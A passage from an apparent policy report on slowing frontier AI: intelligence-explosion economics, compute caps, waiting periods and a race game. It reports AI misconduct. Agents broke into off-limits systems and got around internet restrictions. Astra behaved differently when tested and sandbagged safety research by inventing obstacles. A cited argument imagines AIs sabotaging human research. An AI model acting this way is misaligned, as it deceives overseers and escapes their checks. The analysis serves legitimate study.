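There is good evidence that engineering helps. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software in its coding product can cut agents' attempts to compromise off-limits systems by more than 99%. It also believes that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Training can also help. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training* reports that mixing a little practice in honesty and similar traits into a model's training improved its results on 44 of 53 tests. These are mostly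 OpenAI's findings about its own products, and it is easier to catch an attack when you know what it looked like. But together with the spread in Gray Swan's rates, they make a reasonable case that a company with a badly behaved model should fix it before anyone asks the whole industry to wait.

The missed signs complicate that case. On 27 June OpenAI needed somebody to stop a test, not a new technique, and stopping would have lost it some days of results. It has since told staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule is both better engineering and a way of slowing down, and OpenAI adopted it only after a break-in at another company. That makes Zuckerberg's argument that each company already has enough reason to go no faster than is safe look weaker.

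None of this shows that the next model should be delayed. The research model already existed in July, so delaying its successor would not have protected Hugging Face. The argument for slowing frontier development depends on whether stronger models keep finding new openings faster than engineers can close the old ones, as happened in the two days after 6 July. If they do, engineers will need more time between models.

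## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The time engineers have between models depends partly on how much each model helps build the next. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that this help could compound. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

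*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an intelligence explosion is less certain than Good thought. Even with machines doing all the research, progress could slow if each improvement was harder to find than the last or if the research ran short of chips or data. AI can also speed up research without starting a self-sustaining process, in which progress would keep getting faster even if companies added no more researchers or chips.

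### How the loop would work

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets those chips do more, so doubling software quality is equivalent to doubling the number of AI researchers. But good ideas get harder to find. Economists describe this balance with r, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort since the field began doubles.

Take r = 2. Doubling the total effort then doubles quality twice, so a single doubling of quality needs the total to grow by a factor of only 1.41. The next doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last one, but the workforce has doubled in the meantime, so it takes 1.41 ÷ 2 = 0.71 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 6 months, the results are:

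| r | Length of the first three doublings | Software quality after 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6, 4.2 and 3.0 months | About 64 times the start |
| 1 | 6, 6 and 6 months | 8 times |
| 0.5 | 6, 12 and 24 months | 4 times |

If r stayed at 2, the doublings would shorten so quickly that any number of them would fit into about 20 months. That can't happen, because a given set of chips has a limit to what it can do, and r must fall below 1 as software approaches that limit. Nobody knows how far away the limit is, so the model can suggest whether progress would speed up at first, but not where it would end.

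It also assumes, generously, that doubling software quality doubles the workforce, that doubling the workforce doubles the speed of discovery, and that nothing except ideas is scarce. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* likewise ties the AI workforce to software quality and holds the compute for experiments constant. It adds an initial jump in the speed of software progress, which might occur as soon as AI took over the research. A jump would shorten every doubling in the table, but r would still determine whether each was shorter than the last.

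### Estimates of r

The main estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 paper *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central figures for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, where anything above 1 would mean acceleration. But the 90% ranges are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last excludes a slowdown.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, used the central estimates to calculate how much AI progress would speed up. The group includes OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Starting from a first doubling of 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would be ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation, if r held steady and no other bottleneck appeared.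 A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The timing of any speed-up depends heavily on how much a larger workforce accelerates discovery. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which imply that twice as many researchers make discoveries 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to reconcile with their warning that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. If twice as many researchers were only twice as fast, the same r would give a tenfold speed-up in about 23 months instead of 17. If they were only 1.4 times as fast, it would take nearly four years. That would still be an extraordinary acceleration, but governments would have much longer to notice it.

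The data behind r are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. The data also come from years when compute was growing very fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from compute, which would make the true r lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would make r higher. Finally, economists have tested models of this kind on industries that grow by a few per cent a year, so those tests are weak evidence about a workforce that doubles every few months.

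### Experiments need compute

An AI researcher with a good idea still has to test it, usually by training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You, of the research group Epoch AI, that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If the number of researchers rose sharply while the number of chips stayed the same, they would be competing for chips to run their experiments.

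AI could greatly increase the amount of labour available for AI research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI model uses around 500,000 tokens on a job that takes a human researcher a day. If expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. However, chips that are running AI researchers can't run experiments at the same time.

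How much the extra researchers would achieve depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Suppose research labour grows a hundredfold while compute for experiments stays fixed, and both were equally important at the start. In a formula economists often use, research output grows about thirtyfold if labour substitutes easily for compute (an elasticity of substitution of 2). If labour substitutes poorly (an elasticity of 0.5), output less than doubles, however many researchers the company adds.

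Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. Their baseline model suggested that they are substitutes. A second model, which accounted for the growing size of frontier models, suggested that they are complements.

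In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that better algorithms ease the compute bottleneck. Algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps if the experiments stay the same size. But suppose a test is informative only if it uses at least 1% of the compute of a frontier training run. Better algorithms would then make both the test and the frontier run more powerful, but the compute for one frontier run would still cover at most 100 tests. Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, accept that in that case better algorithms don't remove the bottleneck by themselves.

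The disagreement is mostly about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Researchers have had some success in extrapolating from very small models. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains at high compute and fairly small ones at low compute, so researchers who tested it only on small models might have underrated it. AI could get better at extrapolating, or choose its experiments more carefully than people do. The companies have records that could settle much of this disagreement. As an easy first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

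Some steps also take a long time however many researchers are available. Frontier training runs can last three months or more, which is as long as the third doubling in the r = 2 example. Companies can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by finding ways to train with less compute, but nobody knows how much these methods could help.

### The work that AI doesn't do

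If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, a job that took 100 days takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the job would still take 20 days, so it could go at most five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that as AI wrote more code at the company, human review of that code became a bottleneck. Anthropic has since added an automated reviewer, which it thinks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that developers still had to check AI-written code line by line, and quoted a researcher who thinks verification is the real obstacle to autonomous systems. An AI trying to improve itself may go wrong at the first step if it can't tell whether its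 change helped.

The limit on the company's gain rises as AI takes over more of the work, from fivefold when people do 20% of it to tenfold at 10% and a hundredfold at 1%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates progress that makes AI researchers more efficient to run from progress that shrinks the share of tasks only people can do. While that share stays the same, efficiency improvements help less and less, because the parts of research depend on each other. The paper leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so a company could pass the model's test and still run short of chips.

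Chan and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Davidson and others, which found that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle overcome these limits. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow down the rest.

### Code written and progress made

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

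Other measures give smaller gains. In March Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its best model than they would have without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. A METR survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, gave gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. People are not good at judging their own gains. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the trial is a good reason to distrust estimates based on how fast the work feels.

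Faster coding can speed up AI development by much less than it speeds up the coding itself. Suppose writing code is a third of the work of improving a model. If AI made only that third three times faster, Amdahl's law implies that the whole job would go about 1.3 times faster. AI companies may do better, because AI helps them with other steps too. But they still have to run experiments with the code, find improvements that work, and use them to build a better model.

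Anthropic also tests each new model on a research task, in which the model must speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. However, the test program has plenty of room for improvement. A company that already gets half the possible speed out of its chips can at most double that speed, however capable the AI is.

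In a more ambitious project, AI agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

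Choosing what to do next is harder for AI models. Anthropic selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and had its models suggest a next step. A second model, which was shown how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The models are therefore useful for catching mistakes, but the test doesn't show that they could direct a research programme.

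Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's measurements, the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, its agents ran for 3.1 working days for every working day of a person in its research organisation, up from less than one before June. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though the company also had more compute.

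OpenAI cautions that its overall progress probably won't increase as fast as these measures. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents did. The company says it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

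### What the companies say, and what outsiders can check

Three days after those figures appeared, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane, wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", but that AI was already accelerating parts of the research (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same month that he strongly expected the current speed of progress could continue until AI was improving itself.

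Anthropic set out three possible futures in June:

- **The trend stalls.** Research judgement might not improve with more training, or chips and electricity might run short. Existing AI would still change the economy as it spread. Anthropic thinks this unlikely.
- **AI does most of the development, but people set its direction.** Each person would accomplish far more, while work such as review limited the overall pace. Anthropic thinks its evidence points towards this future.
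- **AI designs and builds its own successors.** Compute would then largely determine the pace, and people would mostly oversee and check the work. Anthropic considers this plausible and is least certain how alignment would turn out.

Amodei's claim that progress has been drastically faster since the summer goes further than saying that AI writes most of the code, and nobody outside the companies can properly check his claim. The companies also have conflicting incentives. A company that sells coding agents gains from showing how much work they do, but saying that its AI is close to building its successor also invites regulation.

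The best-known independent measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete with about 50% success. It used to double roughly every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled every three or four months. This is good evidence that progress sped up. But the speed-up began when AI wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so automated research can't have started it. New training methods are a likelier cause, and companies were also hiring quickly and buying more chips.

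A better test would be whether algorithms are now improving faster for a given amount of human work and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how much better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, ranging from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold a year for all stages of development together. These estimates are hard to update because outsiders have little reliable information about the compute used to train models since 2024. An acceleration that began this summer might therefore not show up in public data.

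### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues combine the available estimates into a rough test of whether acceleration is self-sustaining. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on many benchmarks. They calculate that for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the gain has been about 9% per point.

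When algorithms become twice as efficient, a model gains about 4.5 points on the index. Each point raises research productivity by 9%, so the gain raises it by about half, but it would have to roughly double to sustain the acceleration. If the number of people and chips stayed constant, each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the one before. Progress doesn't slow down like this today because companies keep adding both. So AI can make research much faster than it would otherwise be, even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration without more people and chips.

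The answer could easily change. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If the true figure is tenfold, the highest estimate they list, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the present 9%. But the threshold would be higher if research effort is growing faster than they assume, because each unit of effort would then be achieving less than they think. It may be growing faster, since OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

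They also believe the 9% has been rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues likewise write that the threshold has not been reached but is probably getting closer. But they cite an earlier version of the same work, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

An acceleration might also be narrower than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests. AI could become superb at improving algorithms, because a computer can quickly score the results, but improve more slowly at open-ended work. In biology, for example, an AI may have to wait for slow and expensive laboratory results. A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous, since AI could also improve quickly at breaking into computers, where success is easy to score.

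### Whether an AI would want a successor

All of this assumes that an AI able to improve itself would do so. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that it might refuse, for the same reason people fear advanced AI. A more capable system may have different goals and be impossible to control, which would threaten the AI that built it as well as people.

Salib, a law professor, imagines a company that trains an AI to make paper clips. The AI earns its rewards by bending metal, so it comes to value bending metal. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward, but the successor finds that casting paper clips is quicker and comes to value casting. The company gets more paper clips, but the first AI has created a powerful competitor for metal. The first AI can't simply copy its goals into the successor, because they are spread across billions of weights that it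 can't interpret any better than people can.

Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it learns to recognise this danger, to improve itself and to align a successor. Salib thinks each of these is harder than the one before. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that, if AIs get to decide, AI progress will level off at about the human level until they solve alignment. If alignment were easier than improving AI, an AI could improve itself without this danger, but then people would probably have solved alignment already, since they know how to improve AI.

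The argument is a useful correction to the idea that any capable AI would automatically try to make itself more powerful. It applies less to how AI improves today, when companies decide to build the next model and assign AI much of the work. Salib acknowledges that people might keep improving AI themselves, and he excludes tools that don't understand their own goals. Those exceptions cover most of what Anthropic and OpenAI describe.

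Experience since 2024 also weakens one of Salib's assumptions. He noted that GPT-4 could explain the danger of a misaligned successor but wasn't very good at AI research. Today's models can also explain the danger, yet they do a large part of the research on their successors. To refuse this work, a model would need to understand the danger and have lasting goals that a successor could frustrate. Most of the agents in the July attack were trying to pass a test, and a better model next year would not have stopped them from passing it. Models with longer-term goals might behave more as Salib expects.

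Even an AI reluctant to train a successor could speed up research without changing its goals, by finding ways to run the same weights with less compute and then running more copies. Salib replies that copies might become rivals if each cared only about its own success. The July agents, most of which ran on the same model, shared their discoveries, though no agent lost anything when another succeeded. More copies would not help with tasks the model can't do, so if the AI refused to train a successor, those tasks would eventually limit the speedup, as Amdahl's law describes.

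Salib suggests that AIs might go further and sabotage human research, by corrupting data or adding bugs, to stop people from building something more capable. That might delay a dangerous model, but an AI that secretly sabotages its developers is already badly misaligned, and the developers would try to train the reluctance out of it. The delay would also end once the AI could align a successor with itself. Salib thinks people would have a fighting chance of solving alignment before then. If they didn't, the AI could start improving itself again, with successors that shared its goals instead of people's.

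## How much time a slowdown would gain

Postponing a model by six weeks may not delay any danger by six weeks. The important date for safety is when AI first becomes able to do some particular harm, or to do all the research on its successors, and that depends on everything the company does in the meantime. Anthropic and OpenAI both held work back in 2026, and the effects were quite different from what the headlines suggested.

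### What the companies held back

Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks to protect the weights better against theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it in January if he wasn't satisfied with the progress, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

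Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, where it listed the delay among the risks to investors and described it as lasting more than a month. The blogger is scornful of the company but believes that it did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Its third measure, the 14-day rule, exempts whatever research Anthropic classes as safety research.

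OpenAI's measures disrupted more of its work. It paused training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or reach the internet. It then let jobs resume one at a time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

In September OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that this had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. The suspension followed more security incidents. In one of them, an agent on a training task got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, and users' images leaked. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma"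 Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* said it was unclear whether the suspension had ended.

### Astra and the rule about halting

OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* had seemed to require something stronger. The April 2025 version defines a Critical level of capability at which a model needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The rule for that level was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met the standard.

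On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for instance, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI did not halt development, but listed steps it was taking "so that further development of this model happens safely and securely". *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company paused activities that fell short of stricter security requirements and said it would slow the rest until it had the right safeguards.

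Tests of dangerous capabilities are imprecise, so a company will usually be unsure whether a model near a capability level has reached it. OpenAI can correctly point out that failing to rule out a level is different from reaching it, but a rule that applies only once the company is sure will tend to apply late. The company also decides when it is sure. An internal group of leaders recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's top management can reject the recommendation.

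OpenAI used the following weeks to isolate its test environments and extend its monitoring, then released the model. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that wants AI development to slow down, reports the safety testers' findings in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). Astra could detect that it was in a test about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe. The slowdown therefore gave OpenAI time to improve its security, but it ended before anyone had established whether the model was safe.

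### Why six weeks gain two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of the pretraining run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The estimate comes from a computer simulation of AI progress. In it, capability depends on how much compute a company has used for training and how efficient its software is, and the software improves as people and AI models run experiments. Nobody knows the right assumptions, so the group runs the simulation with many different ones and reports the median result.

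A six-week delay gains so little because the research doesn't stop. Anthropic's staff and models keep testing ideas during those weeks, and the postponed run can use whatever they find. If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, a 90-day run that starts six weeks late would need only about 69 days to reach the same level. It would therefore finish about three weeks late instead of six. Later models could make up most of the remaining delay, because the research they depend on wasn't postponed.

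Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay. One likely reason is that it treats a better algorithm as if it improved all the company's past training runs, when the company must train again to benefit. But even if the true figure were five times as high, six weeks of delay would gain about two weeks at most.

The dates in these simulations are much less reliable. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. They moved their forecast earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

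ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant of the same model in which AI improves slowly at judging whether a good test result will be useful in practice. With fast improvement, the variant has AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by June 2027. With slow improvement the date is February 2029. Those 20 months are far more than the delay or the waiting period would gain, so nobody should plan around the exact date. The comparison between measures is sturdier, because the same assumptions apply to each of them.

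The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, so a low estimate suits its argument. However, it expects Anthropic's other measure, the 14-day rule, to have a larger effect. Lifland estimates that if the company followed the rule throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

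### A wait before each new generation

A wait gains more than a single delay because it recurs. Amodei compares his proposed 60 to 90 days to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. The growth model from the previous section gives a rough idea of the effect. Take r = 2, so that each doubling of software quality takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, and let each doubling be one generation of models. If the first takes 6 months, ten doublings take

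6 + 4.2 + 3.0 + 2.1 + … ≈ 20 months.

A wait of 90 days, or about three months, between each generation and the next would raise the total from 20 months to 47, because the nine waits add 27 months. The wait matters most near the end, where the tenth doubling would otherwise take about eight days. The last five doublings together would take 18 months instead of about three.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a similar calculation for Anthropic's 14-day rule. He supposes that six more generations would bring AI to the point where the company could no longer stop it, so the rule gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. He finds this so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He acknowledges that the calculation is generous to Anthropic, because it assumes no progress during the 14 days.

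That assumption is the weakest part of both calculations. A company that can't yet use its newest model for research can still use the previous one. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, 90 days with the old one achieve as much as 45 with the new one, so the wait delays research by 45 days. If the new model would have made research only 10% faster, the delay is about eight days. The table repeats the calculation for the ten doublings. In the middle column, research stops during each wait, and in the last column, it continues with the best model whose wait is over.

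| Wait | Research stops | Research continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 months | 20 months |
| 14 days | 24 months | 22 months |
| 60 days | 38 months | 28 months |
| 90 days | 47 months | 31 months |

The 90-day wait now gains 11 months instead of 27. Estimates from the AI Futures Project's more detailed model are lower still. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses that model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, again because research continues with a model that is only slightly behind. Lifland's own estimate is that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. All these estimates are shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

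These estimates also assume strict enforcement. Lifland's estimate applies the wait to every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid the wait by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. To prevent this, a regulator would need a reliable measure of capability and would have to compare each new model with the last one that had completed the wait.

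The result also depends on r. If r is 0.5, the first three doublings take 42 months without any rule, and two 90-day waits add at most six months. A wait adds proportionally more time in the fast scenarios that worry people most.

A wait also adds time at a better moment than a single delay does. In the 90-day case where research continues, the last five doublings take about eight months instead of three, which is when a regulator would have the least time to react. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause that ends before the critical period may not lengthen that period and might even shorten it. It therefore favours measures that people can tighten as they learn more. Amodei's proposal allows this, because an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic's six-week delay looks more like the early pause that the essay warns about.

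### Limiting compute

A limit on compute affects experiments, AI researchers and training runs, so a company can't escape it by moving work from one to another. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, another publication of the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that governments then cap the share used for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A year is the bottom of Amodei's range, but they think it would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more lasting.

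The example company uses 64% of its compute on capabilities research. A 15% cap would halve that slightly more than twice. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every 9 months (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If the company's own compute grew at that rate, the cap would return its capabilities research to the amount of compute it had about 19 months earlier. Nineteen months after the cap began, 15% of the company's compute would be as much as 64% was at the start. A fixed share is therefore a large one-time cut. To keep progress slow, a regulator would have to keep lowering the share or limit total compute.

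*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines slower growth in compute instead of a cut. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves how fast the length of task AI can complete grows. If that length now doubles every four months, going from tasks that take a person one day to tasks that take a working month of 20 days requires 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months. At half the growth rate, with compute doubling every 18 months instead of every nine, the same progress would take about 35 months. That is a delay of about a year and a half, much more than a 90-day wait is likely to gain.

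But the model assumes that better algorithms come from more compute for experiments, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. If such an explosion is possible, people would need extra time most, but slower growth in compute would gain less of it than the model estimates.

Growth in compute may slow even without a cap. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted in 2025 that bigger projects would take longer to build and that investors would become more cautious. The later figures fit some kind of slowdown, since a doubling every nine months is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A cap gains time only to the extent that it holds compute below what companies would have had without it.

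A cap on research also lets companies keep their chips. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a burst of progress after a limit on compute: the limit ends suddenly, and developers can catch up to where they would have been without it. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, the company would use most of the freed chips to serve customers, and it could return them to research almost immediately if the government dropped the rule.

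### Delaying release and delaying internal use

When a company holds back a release, its own researchers can still use the model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count this as pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before. A later release gives outsiders time, for example to repair software before criminals can use the model to attack it. But it doesn't postpone the date when the model can improve its successor, and might even bring that date forward. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 19% of its compute to serve customers. A company that held back a popular model could move some of that compute to research, although it would also lose revenue that pays for more compute.

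In November, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 2026). These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

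Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The July attack supports this, since most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. A hold on releases therefore can't replace a limit on internal use. During a long hold, governments and the public would also judge AI by models much weaker than the ones doing the research.

The 14-day rule stops Anthropic from using a new model to improve its successor, but it wouldn't stop the company from selling that model on the first day. A company worried about misuse as well as self-improvement needs to restrict sales too.

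### Whether researchers could use the time

The delays so far allowed some of the work that Amodei wants done in the extra time, mostly in security. But a pause that doesn't exempt safety work can interrupt it too. In August a significant number of OpenAI's research jobs were on hold until staff could move them to safer systems, and the company had to move its safety and alignment work first so that it could continue. Larsen and Dean's proposal avoids this problem by limiting only capabilities research. In their example, the share of compute for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%.

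AI models would do much of the extra research, and they may do safety research less well than capabilities research. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. After staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, they gave it matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research.

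If all safety research suffered the same shortfall, a year of it would produce what should take seven and a half months. The real loss is probably smaller, because people do part of the work and the finding covers only some kinds of task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so the shortfall is not a fixed property of AI models. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, agents did far better than people, which shows how useful AI can be to safety research when it tries.

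The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved, for example, teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. A refusal would also have set the researchers back less, because they would have known to do the work themselves. Instead, OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and the company did not find the exact cause.

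Anthropic's 14-day rule has an exemption that lets a new model work on safety before it works on capabilities. That order is sensible if the model does the work honestly. If it behaved as Astra did, researchers could end the 14 days believing that a method had failed when the model had not tried. They would have to check its work by hand or repeat it with an older model, and two weeks leaves little time for either.

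## Whether rival companies and countries would slow together

A company that waits alone loses part of its lead to rivals that continue. This is one reason the delays of 2026 were so short, and why people who want a longer delay, from Amodei to the campaigners for a halt, want rivals to join. Whether rivals would join depends on what they could gain by continuing and how dangerous they think continuing would be.

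### A game between two rivals

Suppose two rival companies or countries compete for a prize worth 10. If both slow down or both race, they share it equally. If only one races, it takes the whole prize. Both would lose 50 in a catastrophe, no matter who caused it, and the chance of one is 2% if both slow down and 18% if both race. Each rival's expected result is its share of the prize minus 50 times the chance of catastrophe, so each gets 5 − 1 = 4 if both slow down and 5 − 9 = −4 if both race.

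The outcome then depends on how much danger a lone racer brings:

| What the rivals do | Lone racer brings a 10% chance | Lone racer brings a 15% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both pace | 4 each | 4 each |
| One races, one paces | Racer 5, pacer −5 | Racer 2.5, pacer −7.5 |
| Both race | −4 each | −4 each |

At 10%, each rival does better by racing whatever the other does. If the other paces, racing yields 5 rather than 4, and if the other races, it yields −4 rather than −5. So both race and end up with −4, although both would have got 4 by pacing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, since a rival that is certain the other will pace still gains by racing.

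At 15%, racing alone yields only 2.5, so each rival prefers to pace if the other does. But a rival that expects the other to race will also race, because pacing alone yields −7.5. If the chance that the other paces is q, pacing yields 11.5q − 7.5 on average and racing yields 6.5q − 4, so pacing is better when q is above 70%. Inspectors who can make each side that confident that the other is pacing may be enough, without punishment.

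The switch between the two games comes at 12%. Below that, racing has to be penalised. In the 10% game, a penalty of just over 1 is enough, but if inspectors catch only half of the cheats, it has to be more than 2. The other rival can also penalise a cheat by starting to race, which leaves the cheat with −4 instead of 5. That threat is believable because racing is the better response to a rival that races, but it works only if the other side discovers the cheating early enough to catch up.

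The numbers are invented, and real rivals can choose any speed and change it later. Still, the game shows why people who agree that a joint slowdown would be good can disagree about what it requires. It also matters that both rivals see the danger. If one puts the danger at 15% and the other at 10%, the second will race, and the first, expecting this, will race too. If both think there is no danger, they gain nothing by agreeing to slow down, since each gets 5 whether both race or both pace.

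### Agreements between companies

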